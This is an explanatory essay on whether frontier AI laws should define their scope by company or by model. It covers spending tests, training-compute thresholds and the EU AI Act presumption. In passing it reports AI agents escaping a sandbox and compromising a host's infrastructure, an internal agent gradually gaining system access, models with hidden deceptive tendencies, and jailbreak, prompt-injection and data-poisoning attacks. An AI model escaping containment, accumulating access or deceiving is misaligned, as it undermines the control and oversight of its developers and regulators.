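# Regulating frontier AI by company or by model: whom each kind of rule covers and misses

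## What a scope rule does, and the tests used to write one

Frontier AI laws regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, known as frontier models, and the companies that build them. Since 2023, legislators in the United States and the European Union have written several such laws, mostly to prevent rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a major cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. Each law needs a scope rule, the clause that defines whom it covers. The rule can depend on a feature of the company, such as its revenue or research spending, or on a feature of the model, such as the computation used to train it or the tasks it can perform. Some laws require both. The choice determines which firms must publish safety plans and submit to audits, and which are exempt.

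These laws target a handful of firms because few could cause the harm in question. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Models that could plausibly contribute to such an incident cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American firms make them. Far more companies train or adapt less capable models. Audits and security programs that a large company can afford might bankrupt a start-up, which is why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that obligations should match the risk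 an actor creates. The government also has few officials with technical expertise, and reviewing harmless models leaves them less time for dangerous ones.

Novelty is another reason to single out the frontier. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, point out that nobody can reliably predict before training what the most advanced models will be able to do, and that some of their abilities stay unknown for a while afterward. A regulator who wants early warning of new abilities therefore needs information from the firms developing those models.

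Ideally a scope rule would cover exactly those developers whose work could end in catastrophe, but nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to write that rule. Leaving the word "frontier" undefined would be worse because, as Bullock and colleagues argue, some firms would comply needlessly out of caution while others would break the law without knowing it. So legislators use a proxy, something they can measure that stands in for the danger. It is usually a threshold, a number above which the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to the proxies in most AI bills, but they accept the use of proxies in general, since the law "uses proxies all the time".

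A proxy always fits imperfectly, as US banking law shows. Bommasani and colleagues use the example of banks with $250 billion or more in assets, which face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve because the collapse of a very large bank can drag down others. The rule uses size as a proxy for that danger. Imagine a bank with $260 billion in cautious, well-secured loans. The rule covers it although it threatens no one. This is over-inclusion, which means covering someone the rule was not meant to reach. A bank with $240 billion in reckless bets escapes the rule, an example of under-inclusion, which means missing someone it was meant to reach. Lowering the threshold to $200 billion would bring in the reckless bank, along with a number of harmless ones. Raising it would free the cautious bank and perhaps some dangerous ones too. As long as size is an imperfect measure of danger, moving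 the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better proxy.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. Under-inclusion leaves out the systems that prompted the law. How much either error matters probably depends on what the law requires. If it requires only a published safety plan, a harmless firm covered by mistake loses some staff time, so legislators can define the law's scope broadly. If it requires a government license before release, the same mistake could keep a useful product off the market for months.

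Developers also respond to the threshold. Bullock and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A firm that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to stay just under the threshold, whatever its models can do.

### The trigger and the duties

A law's trigger is the condition that brings a company or a model under it. Its duties are what it then requires, such as safety plans, reports or audits. Debates about "regulating companies" and "regulating models" often fail to distinguish triggers from duties. A trigger can concern either the company or the model, and so can a duty, which makes four combinations.

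| | Duties that concern the company | Duties that concern the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: a feature of the company | A bank with $250 billion or more in assets comes under closer supervision as a firm. | A developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research must keep an up-to-date document on intended behavior for every model it offers the public. |
| Trigger: a feature of the model | A developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations must guard against sabotage by insiders across the whole firm. | A drug maker must meet requirements for each new drug. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would publish a report on each new model above 10^26 operations. |

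The examples in the mixed cells combine illustrations from Ball and Ramakrishnan. In one cell, a statute could apply to any developer that has trained at least one very large model, and govern how that developer vets new employees, protects its secret algorithms and makes decisions internally. None of these is a property of the model that triggered the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this design would secure many of the benefits of regulating the company but keep the weaknesses of a model-based trigger. In the other cell, the law covers a company because of its research budget, and the duty applies to each of its models separately.

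Separating a rule's trigger from its duties makes it easier to see what an argument proves. Evidence that training computation predicts danger poorly counts against using it as a trigger, but has no bearing on whether a covered firm should report on each model it releases. Likewise, evidence that the worst risks lie in a firm's security practices supports placing duties on the company, but doesn't show that revenue or spending is the right way to choose which companies to cover.

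Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill, would regulate almost entirely by company. It would require every AI company to obtain a federal charter and give board seats to labor and public-interest representatives. Congress would charter companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter the rest. The framework also has a rule for models, which would require federal approval before high-risk systems are released. But it does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes, so it is still unclear exactly which companies it would cover.

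### How a frontier model is made

The features of a model that a law can use depend on how developers make it. They begin with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that represents nearly the entire internet. Pretraining at this scale needs resources that outsiders can track. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could therefore see which companies were scaling up, and could roughly forecast a new model's capabilities from "scaling laws", the regular relationships between training inputs and performance.

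Post-training turns the raw predictor into something people can use. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that pretraining was once generally thought to use about 99 percent of the computation. Then in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and other developers soon copied the approach. By mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of the total, and many expected the share to grow. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that capability gains increasingly came from post-training, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

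Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

Other parties can build on a developer's model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often by a company that did not build it, to suit it to a particular job. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot control who fine-tunes it. In distillation, a developer trains a new, usually smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains much of the stronger one's ability at a fraction of the cost, and its own training compute may look modest.

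After training, a model still uses computation each time it answers, which is called inference compute. A reasoning model does better on many tasks when it uses more inference compute, so an operator can improve its results without training it further.

Customers use a product built around one or more models. The surrounding software, called scaffolding, may let a model search the web or run programs, or split a large task among many copies of the model working in parallel. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the abilities and risks of these systems come increasingly from the scaffolding and the inference compute as well as from the underlying model.

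A scope rule faces two complications. First, different firms can carry out different stages, so "the developer" may be hard to identify. Second, the quantities a law might use become known at different times. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, in order to budget for it, but test results exist only once the model does, and the number of users is known only after release. Some duties have to apply early, because a firm that discovers after release that a law covers it cannot go back and follow rules about how to choose its training data.

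### The four tests

A company test bases a rule's scope on a feature of the firm, an approach the literature calls entity-based regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

A compute test covers models whose training compute exceeds a set threshold. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, that it is fairly easy to measure, and that the expense of reaching the threshold keeps small developers outside the rule.

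A capability test decides whether a rule covers a model by what the model can do, as shown by standardized tasks or judged by an official. It tracks risk more directly than a compute test, since compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. It is also much harder to apply with certainty.

A combined test covers a developer only if both the model and the company meet set conditions. Anthropic's proposed federal framework uses this kind of test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as covering developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Adding a second condition can only shrink the group a law covers. It spares firms that one test alone would cover needlessly, but it also misses every developer that fails either condition, however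 dangerous its model.

Legislators could also count a model's users. The European Union counts users of online platforms, which face stricter rules once they reach 45 million a month. In frontier AI law, the number of users has so far been a secondary test, one of several factors that the EU's AI Act allows officials to weigh.

### From the 2023 executive order to the bills of 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced a compute test for reporting in October 2023, but a later administration rescinded the order. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. That September Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier law. The governors of California and New York signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act in late 2025, the Daily Herald reported, and New York amended its scope rule in March 2026 to follow California's. Illinois followed on July 6, when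 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). Federal activity picked up in the same months. OpenAI published a blueprint for a national law on June 2, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which led to the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). By December 4 Hashim, Irwin and Ford, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), counted three serious frontier bills in Congress, none of which has become law: the revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

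## The case for regulating the company

The case for a company test rests largely on a paper that Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan published with the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in July 2025. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Ball, a policy analyst, worked on the paper before he joined the White House, where he became the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. They started from a flaw that many critics had found in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that used training compute to decide whom it covered. Ball later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he saw the paper as a small repair. It proposed a better version of one component that many laws would need, but no policy of its own.

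Ball and Ramakrishnan compare rules for companies with rules for models and rules for uses. Use-based regulation puts duties on whoever applies AI to a particular purpose, such as hiring. Their example is HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that materially affected a consumer's access to things such as jobs, loans and health care. It counted small steps toward a decision as decisions, so an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that users could do much about the worst risks. If training gives a model a tendency to deceive, its customers will rarely be able to detect it and may themselves be deceived.

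They argue against model-based triggers. Training compute, they say, is hard to define and is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, and a capability trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. The rest of their argument is a positive case for regulating the company.

### The sample text

One part of the sample statute defines an activity, "covered artificial intelligence research and development", and the other sets how much spending on it brings a firm under the law.

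The activity is any work intended to develop or train advanced AI models on large and varied datasets. The models must be meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, solve problems in several domains, and show adaptability or reasoning at or above the level of typical human cognition. This aim can be "express or foreseeable", so a company can be covered even if it never states it. Because the aim must be broad, the definition excludes narrow systems, which the paper leaves to other laws. For example, an insurer could spend $2 billion on software that only processes claims and not be a covered developer.

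A "covered frontier developer" is anyone whose spending on this activity passed $1 billion last calendar year or is due to pass it this year. If a company spends $700 million in 2026 and budgets $1.2 billion for 2027, the law would cover it from the start of 2027, before it had trained anything with the new money. If it spent the full budget, the law would still cover it in 2028, even if it had cut its research by then. The clause on plans lets duties begin before a dangerous model exists. It is also the weakest part of the text, because a company can revise a plan, or dispute what the plan was, more easily than it can dispute money already spent.

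The definition still depends on a description of models. Someone has to judge whether a research program aims at general ability, and an accountant can't apply a standard like "typical human cognition". The answer is obvious for a company that spends billions on general-purpose chatbots, but less so for one that trains large models to run robots or design materials. However, the question comes up once per firm rather than with every model, and a drafter probably can't improve on that.

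Ball and Ramakrishnan call the text illustrative. Legislators could change the amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine several measures. In the podcast interview, Ball added that the right measure depends on the risk. He said a consumer protection law might count a product's users, while a law about catastrophes should measure research spending, perhaps over the last 12 or 24 months.

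Some legislators have drafted spending tests with much lower thresholds. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It applies to a company that spent at least $100 million over the past year and has a model that cost at least $5 million, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The second condition makes coverage depend partly on individual models, so someone has to decide which costs belong to which model.

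### Risks outside the model

The paper's central argument is that much of the danger from frontier AI comes from how a company behaves, which rules about models cannot address. Suppose a developer discovers a powerful new training algorithm but guards it badly, and a foreign government steals it and builds very capable models of its own. This could happen even if the developer's models had no flaws and it had never released one. Or suppose the developer hires people without proper vetting, and one of them sabotages the systems that keep its models in check. Its executives might also quietly abolish an internal body set up to catch such problems.

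To regulate dangerous algorithms directly, a legislature would have to describe them in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a good enough description might reveal the secret of how the algorithms work.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models in-house, is harder to address with rules on models. A company might use a powerful model to trade on financial markets without offering it to customers. The danger depends partly on the model and partly on the staff, strategies and other software around it. That software may include smaller models that no threshold covers.

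Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable autonomous agent that has no secret knowledge about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Neither is especially alarming alone, but someone with access to both could use the agent to carry out a long project and the weaker model to supply the knowledge it lacks. A compute test would probably cover only the agent. A system of hundreds of small models working in parallel raises a similar problem, because each may have used too little training compute to be covered.

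Failures can also spread within a company. A developer may use one model to train its successors or to watch for intruders. If that model has hidden bad tendencies, the fault may pass into systems that looked sound when tested separately.

In 2025, failures to contain AI agents were mostly hypothetical. LawAI (2026) reports that within about a year OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious ones, and that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that escapes during testing can do damage before it is released, so a duty that begins at release comes too late. But a company test based on $1 billion of research spending would almost certainly miss the AI Security Institute, which is a government body.

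*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, defines frontier AI as general-purpose "models and systems" no more than a year behind the best. It describes the inclusion of systems as its main difference from the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The broader definition supports the view that a model is too small a unit for judging risk, but it doesn't settle whether the right unit is the system or the whole company.

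### Why spending is easier to follow

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the companies at the frontier to change much more slowly than their models. The reasoning methods introduced with OpenAI's o1 changed how developers built models, but the companies that adopted them were mostly already well-known frontier developers. A threshold based on spending should therefore need fewer revisions than one based on a technical property. It should also be easier to revise, because most legislators can follow a budget but few can assess a new kind of reinforcement learning.

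Ball also argued in the interview that because research and development is tax-deductible, every large American company already tracks its spending on it and could not plausibly complain that counting it was a burden. His host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that companies would if anything overstate the figure, and Ball agreed. This is an unusual advantage for a regulatory threshold, because a company that underreports its research spending to avoid an AI law may also reduce its tax deduction.

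The sample statute's $1 billion test counts only research spending on general-purpose AI, but the figure a large technology company reports for tax can also include research on phones, search engines and warehouse robots. To apply the test, someone would have to separate out the work on general-purpose AI and decide how to divide the cost of engineers and data centers that serve several projects. The tax incentive also does little to stop a company from reporting its total honestly while assigning too little of it to AI.

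Even so, a spending test avoids some of the questions that a compute test raises. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a model's total should include the computation used in failed training runs and the computation used to generate training data. A spending test would count the money spent on both. The method of dividing shared costs would matter mainly for companies near the threshold. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on general-purpose models, for example, would be covered under any honest method.

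A high spending threshold also exempts small firms, which appeals to investors in start-ups. The venture capital firm a16z, which has an interest in lighter rules for the companies it funds, argues that thresholds based on training cost or compute are unlikely to protect start-ups and prefers one based on revenue. But thresholds based on revenue and research spending can cover different companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold would cover a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and nothing to sell, while a revenue threshold would not.

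### What counts as a new model

Model-based laws often require a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model, so they have to define "new". Developers often build a model by fine-tuning an older one, combining several, or putting better scaffolding around one they already have. They also change how they offer models to customers. If every adjustment counts as a new model, a developer that adjusts its chatbot every two weeks would have to publish 26 reports a year, most of them about trivial changes. If only large changes count, the law has to specify how to measure them, perhaps by extra training compute or higher test scores. Ball and Ramakrishnan think any such criteria could easily miss the changes that matter, because the technology moves quickly and nobody is sure which technical features create the danger.

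One proposal would place the duty to disclose on the company. At regular intervals, a covered developer would report whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it was training, storing or deploying, and would describe its tests and precautions. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm.

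Suppose reports are due every three months. In January a developer reports that its tests found nothing new. In February it gives an existing model new scaffolding that lets the model work unattended for several days. This involves no further training, so it would not trigger a rule based on training compute, and lawyers could argue for months about whether the result was a new model. Under the company rule, the developer must disclose the decision if it expects a substantial gain in capability, whether or not the result counts as a new model.

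The paper takes the same approach to model specifications, or model specs, which set out how a developer intends a model to behave. A law that required a new spec for each new model would need to define a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require that a current, published spec cover each product the developer offers to the public. The developer would decide what each spec covers. It could publish a single spec for all its models, as at least some laboratories already do, or write one for a children's tutor and another for a coding agent. To check compliance, an official could pick any product on the market and ask which spec governs it.

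This removes the problem of definition for scheduled reports and specs. It works less well for the disclosures due between reports, because a company that would rather stay quiet can argue over the meaning of "substantial" as easily as over the meaning of "new". Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that new capabilities will remain hard to detect and the risks hard to measure, but they reply that the difficulty then comes from the subject itself and not from an artificial boundary between models. That seems right, but it will be of limited help to an official who has to prove that a developer should have disclosed something between reports.

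Even a statute with a company-wide reporting schedule can require courts to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. A draft federal law that Ball wrote in October 2025 makes anyone who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially changes its parameters, the developer of the fine-tuned version. A court applying that clause would have to decide when a change was substantial enough to produce a different model with a different developer.

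### Banks and drugs

To support their proposal, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law regulates banks and insurers largely as firms, and medicines largely as products. They attribute this difference to how the products behave. Financial services are continuous and change quickly, and a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug takes years to develop, and nothing the manufacturer does after shipping a pill is likely to make that pill more dangerous.

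Ball added in the interview that a drug has traditionally been the same for everyone who takes it. A regulator can therefore run a trial, measure the average effect and decide whether to approve the drug. AI products, by contrast, change all the time and vary from one customer to another.

The comparison with banks fits a developer that runs a model on its own computers for hundreds of millions of users. The developer can alter the model on any day, and attackers keep looking for weaknesses, so an approval would be weak evidence of how safe the service was a few months later. Attackers may find wording that defeats the model's safeguards (jailbreaking), plant instructions on a web page that an AI agent will later read (prompt injection), or slip material into the training data that makes the model malfunction months later. Such attacks could disrupt businesses across the economy even if the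 model had no catastrophic abilities of its own.

Bank supervisors also have tools for conduct that breaks no rule. Ball favors one called a "matter requiring attention", in which an examiner tells a bank that a practice is legal but could grow into a bigger problem, then returns in six months to see what the bank has done. An examiner at an AI developer might flag an internal agent that has gradually gained access to more and more of the company's systems. A regulator that only approved finished products would have no occasion to notice such an agent. Ball would give this work to several competing private bodies, which the government would charter and occasionally audit.

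The comparison fits open-weight models poorly. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw those copies. The model is then like a drug that has shipped, except that anyone with a copy can also alter it. Supervising the company closely does not affect copies already in circulation. The important decision is whether to release the model, which is the kind of decision drug regulators make.

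Banking and AI also differ in how the law identifies the companies it covers. A bank supervisor starts with a list, because every bank needs a charter to operate, but AI developers need no such permission, so the scope rule has to identify them. A bank's size is also part of the danger it poses, whereas heavy spending on AI research is dangerous only if it produces dangerous capabilities or leaves them badly guarded. The argument for regulating by size, as with banks, is stronger for a developer whose service half the economy relies on, but then the number of users would be a better measure than the research budget.

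Secrecy is another difficulty. Ball notes that American bank supervision is confidential by design, partly because news about a bank's health can cause harm. Yet he and Ramakrishnan say that the main task of frontier regulation, for now, may be to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. A system modeled closely on bank supervision could leave everyone except a few examiners knowing little about them.

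Finance combines company rules with other kinds of regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge in their notes that consumer protection laws operate alongside company rules, and they cite a law review article by Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz whose title describes regulating entities and regulating activities as "complementary approaches". The banking example therefore supports company rules as one kind of regulation among several, which is roughly what Ball and Ramakrishnan ask for.

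By 2026 others had extended the analogy. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate their own industry under government oversight. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites FINRA as an example of regulation that keeps pace with its industry. A design published by Lawfare would make the new body's rules legally binding on all frontier developers, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling. Either way, the government would need a test for deciding which developers had to join.

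The US government came closer to regulating AI like a drug in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next one. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Ball had already opposed drug-style licensing that April, arguing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body and that licensing would concentrate too much power. In his June essay for Hyperdimensional, *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that a supposedly voluntary federal testing program had become a compulsory approval system.

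Ball has a stake in this argument. He announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was going to build a frontier policy team at the company, though he states that the June essay does not express OpenAI's views. He also objects to approval before release, which is a duty a rule imposes and is separate from whom the rule covers. A government could license companies as well as models, and it could use a compute threshold to require only a published report.

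### What the authors concede

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer their ideas "in an exploratory rather than dogmatic spirit". They want rules about models and uses to play a smaller part but not disappear, and they allow that company rules may deserve a more modest role than they propose. In a note, they accept that a law might reasonably cover any developer whose system clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities, if legislators draft it cautiously. They recognize that companies might split themselves up to stay below a spending threshold, but they expect courts to handle this. They worry more that dangerous capabilities might spread to smaller firms.

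They also leave open what a covered company would have to do, partly because the two of them may disagree. The same trigger could be used with light or strict duties. The lightest would require the company to disclose its riskiest activities. Stricter ones might require it to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to hire independent auditors before its most dangerous decisions. The strictest would resemble the regulation of nuclear power, with operating licenses and continuous inspection.

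Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a mixed design, in which a single large model brings the whole company under the law, could be a sensible intermediate step toward a company trigger. The model might qualify by using more than 10^26 operations or at least $100 million worth of computing power.

This design would keep most of what is persuasive in their paper. It could require a developer to guard its algorithms, vet its staff and control how it used models internally. Those duties could extend to its small models too, including the weak one that contains information about biological weapons. The developer could report every three months and decide for itself where one model ended and the next began. Officials would need to establish only once that one of its models had crossed the threshold. The paper's strongest arguments support duties that apply to the whole company, and a legislature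 can accept those arguments without adopting a spending test.

The arguments that do favor a company trigger are narrower. Generalists can understand spending more easily than training compute, and a spending threshold may last longer. The clause on planned spending brings a newcomer under the law before it finishes its first large model, although a compute test could count planned training runs too. A spending test would also cover a rich developer that built something dangerous using only small models. The value of these advantages depends mainly on how well training compute still identifies the leading developers, and if it does so reliably, the intermediate design loses little.

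### Support and criticism since 2025

Ball has accepted a mix of company and model rules. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, after the new reasoning models impressed him, according to Wiblin. SB 53 keeps the compute threshold that Ball dislikes and adds a company test. Most of its requirements apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations by developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law differs from Ball and Ramakrishnan's intermediate design, in which a single large model would subject the whole company to regulation.

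His own legislative work stayed closer to the paper. In October 2025 he published *Be It Enacted* on Hyperdimensional, proposing a federal law that would override state AI laws. His draft statute from that month defines "frontier AI research and development" with almost the same opening words as the Carnegie text.

Bommasani and colleagues published the criticism most relevant to the proposal a few weeks before it came out. They warned that company thresholds could cover large, established businesses from other industries that were only exploring AI, because a figure for the whole firm may not separate its AI work from everything else. That is a serious objection to a test based on total revenue. The sample text largely avoids the problem by counting only money spent on general-purpose AI, so a supermarket chain trying out chatbots would not be covered. However, a company that spends $1 billion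 and reaches the frontier would be treated the same as one that spends as much and falls well short, because the test depends on the purpose of the research rather than its results.

Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but call them "wholly incomplete" as a response to the wider problems those companies exploit and worsen, such as concentrated markets and commercial surveillance. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would also enforce competition and protect personal data. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the new risks of the most advanced systems, so the two positions are compatible. The dispute is over whether Congress would go on to address the wider problems after passing a law for a handful of developers.

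## The case for regulating models by training compute

A law that covers a whole company because it trained one large model works only if training compute picks out the right developers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for relying on compute. They call it a "very crude proxy" for risk but prefer it to every other measure a regulator could apply early in a model's life. They would use it only as an initial filter. Developers above the threshold would have to test for dangers, and their further obligations would depend on the results. US environmental officials similarly check first whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and study the ecological risk thoroughly only if it does.

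When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether a law should be based on cost and computation at all, rather than on an evaluation of a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published a month later, points out that evaluating those risks requires slow, expensive tests for dangerous capabilities. Without a filter to select which models need testing, every developer, including start-ups, would have to run those tests on every new model, even the thousands that nobody expects to be dangerous.

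### Why compute makes a usable filter

The strongest argument for regulating by compute is that developers estimate it before training begins. A regulator can therefore ask for the estimate early enough to require developers to protect the model from theft during training.

Compute has also tracked capability. Scaling laws relate compute to a model's loss, roughly its error in predicting text, and models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. Transformer observed in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, and that GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had similar abilities and similar training compute. But the argument links compute to loss, loss to capability and capability to risk, and Heim and Koessler accept that each link is imperfect. On some tasks, performance fell as models grew, then improved when developers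 scaled them up further. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can cope. Reasoning models have since further weakened the link between training compute and capability.

A compute threshold is fairly hard to evade. A developer could make a model do badly on a particular test without making it much less capable, but with a given training method, the developer can't cut compute without getting a worse model. Better algorithms do allow the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress and not evasion, which is fair to the developer but still leaves the regulator with a capable model that the rule doesn't cover.

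Cloud companies can confirm how much computing power a customer used without seeing its code or data. That check is weaker for developers that own their data centers. Transformer doubts that any company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it when it had a good chance of being caught.

A high threshold also exempts small developers because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate the cost at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These estimates cover only chip rental for the final large training run, at an optimistic $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, and leave out staff and experiments.

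### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual approximation for a large language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations training requires per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterward takes about four more.

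Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives the same estimate. It is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well short of 10^26. An imaginary model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would pass the higher figure:

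6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

The formula assumes that every parameter is active for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the calculation should include only the active parameters.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. For example, 35,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations if they ran at 40 percent of peak for 100 days, enough to train the imaginary model. An official who doubts a developer's description of its model could check that description against the chip records.

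The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But Heim and Koessler note that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year, and at that pace it rises by 30 percent in a little over two months. An error of this size is therefore unlikely to keep a frontier model below the threshold.

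### The European Union's presumption

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard would be hard to apply directly, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets it. The model's provider, usually the company that developed it, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

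Suppose a company plans a model that will need 1.4 × 10^25 operations. It should make this estimate before the main pretraining run starts, and it has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows the model will cross the threshold. The notice must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the company reached it. If the estimate had been 9 × 10^24, the company would not have to notify anyone yet, but it would have to keep counting operations throughout the model's development.

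With its notice, the company can argue that the presumption is wrong for its model. The company bears the burden of proof, and its evidence would be actual or forecast test results and details of the model's design and data. It can't argue that its safeguards make a powerful model harmless, because the European Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

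The rebuttal always compares a company's model with the most advanced models at the time. A company that used 1.4 × 10^25 operations in 2023 would have had trouble denying that its model was among the best. By late 2026, a company that used the same amount could have a good case that its model was not. The rebuttal therefore excludes some of the models that a fixed threshold would wrongly cover as the frontier advances, but each company has to prepare its own case and officials have to read it.

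The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It judges this by criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu) requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and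 EU governments had urged one.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). EU legislators had amended the Act a few days earlier, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that they left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable.

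### SB 1047's cost floor

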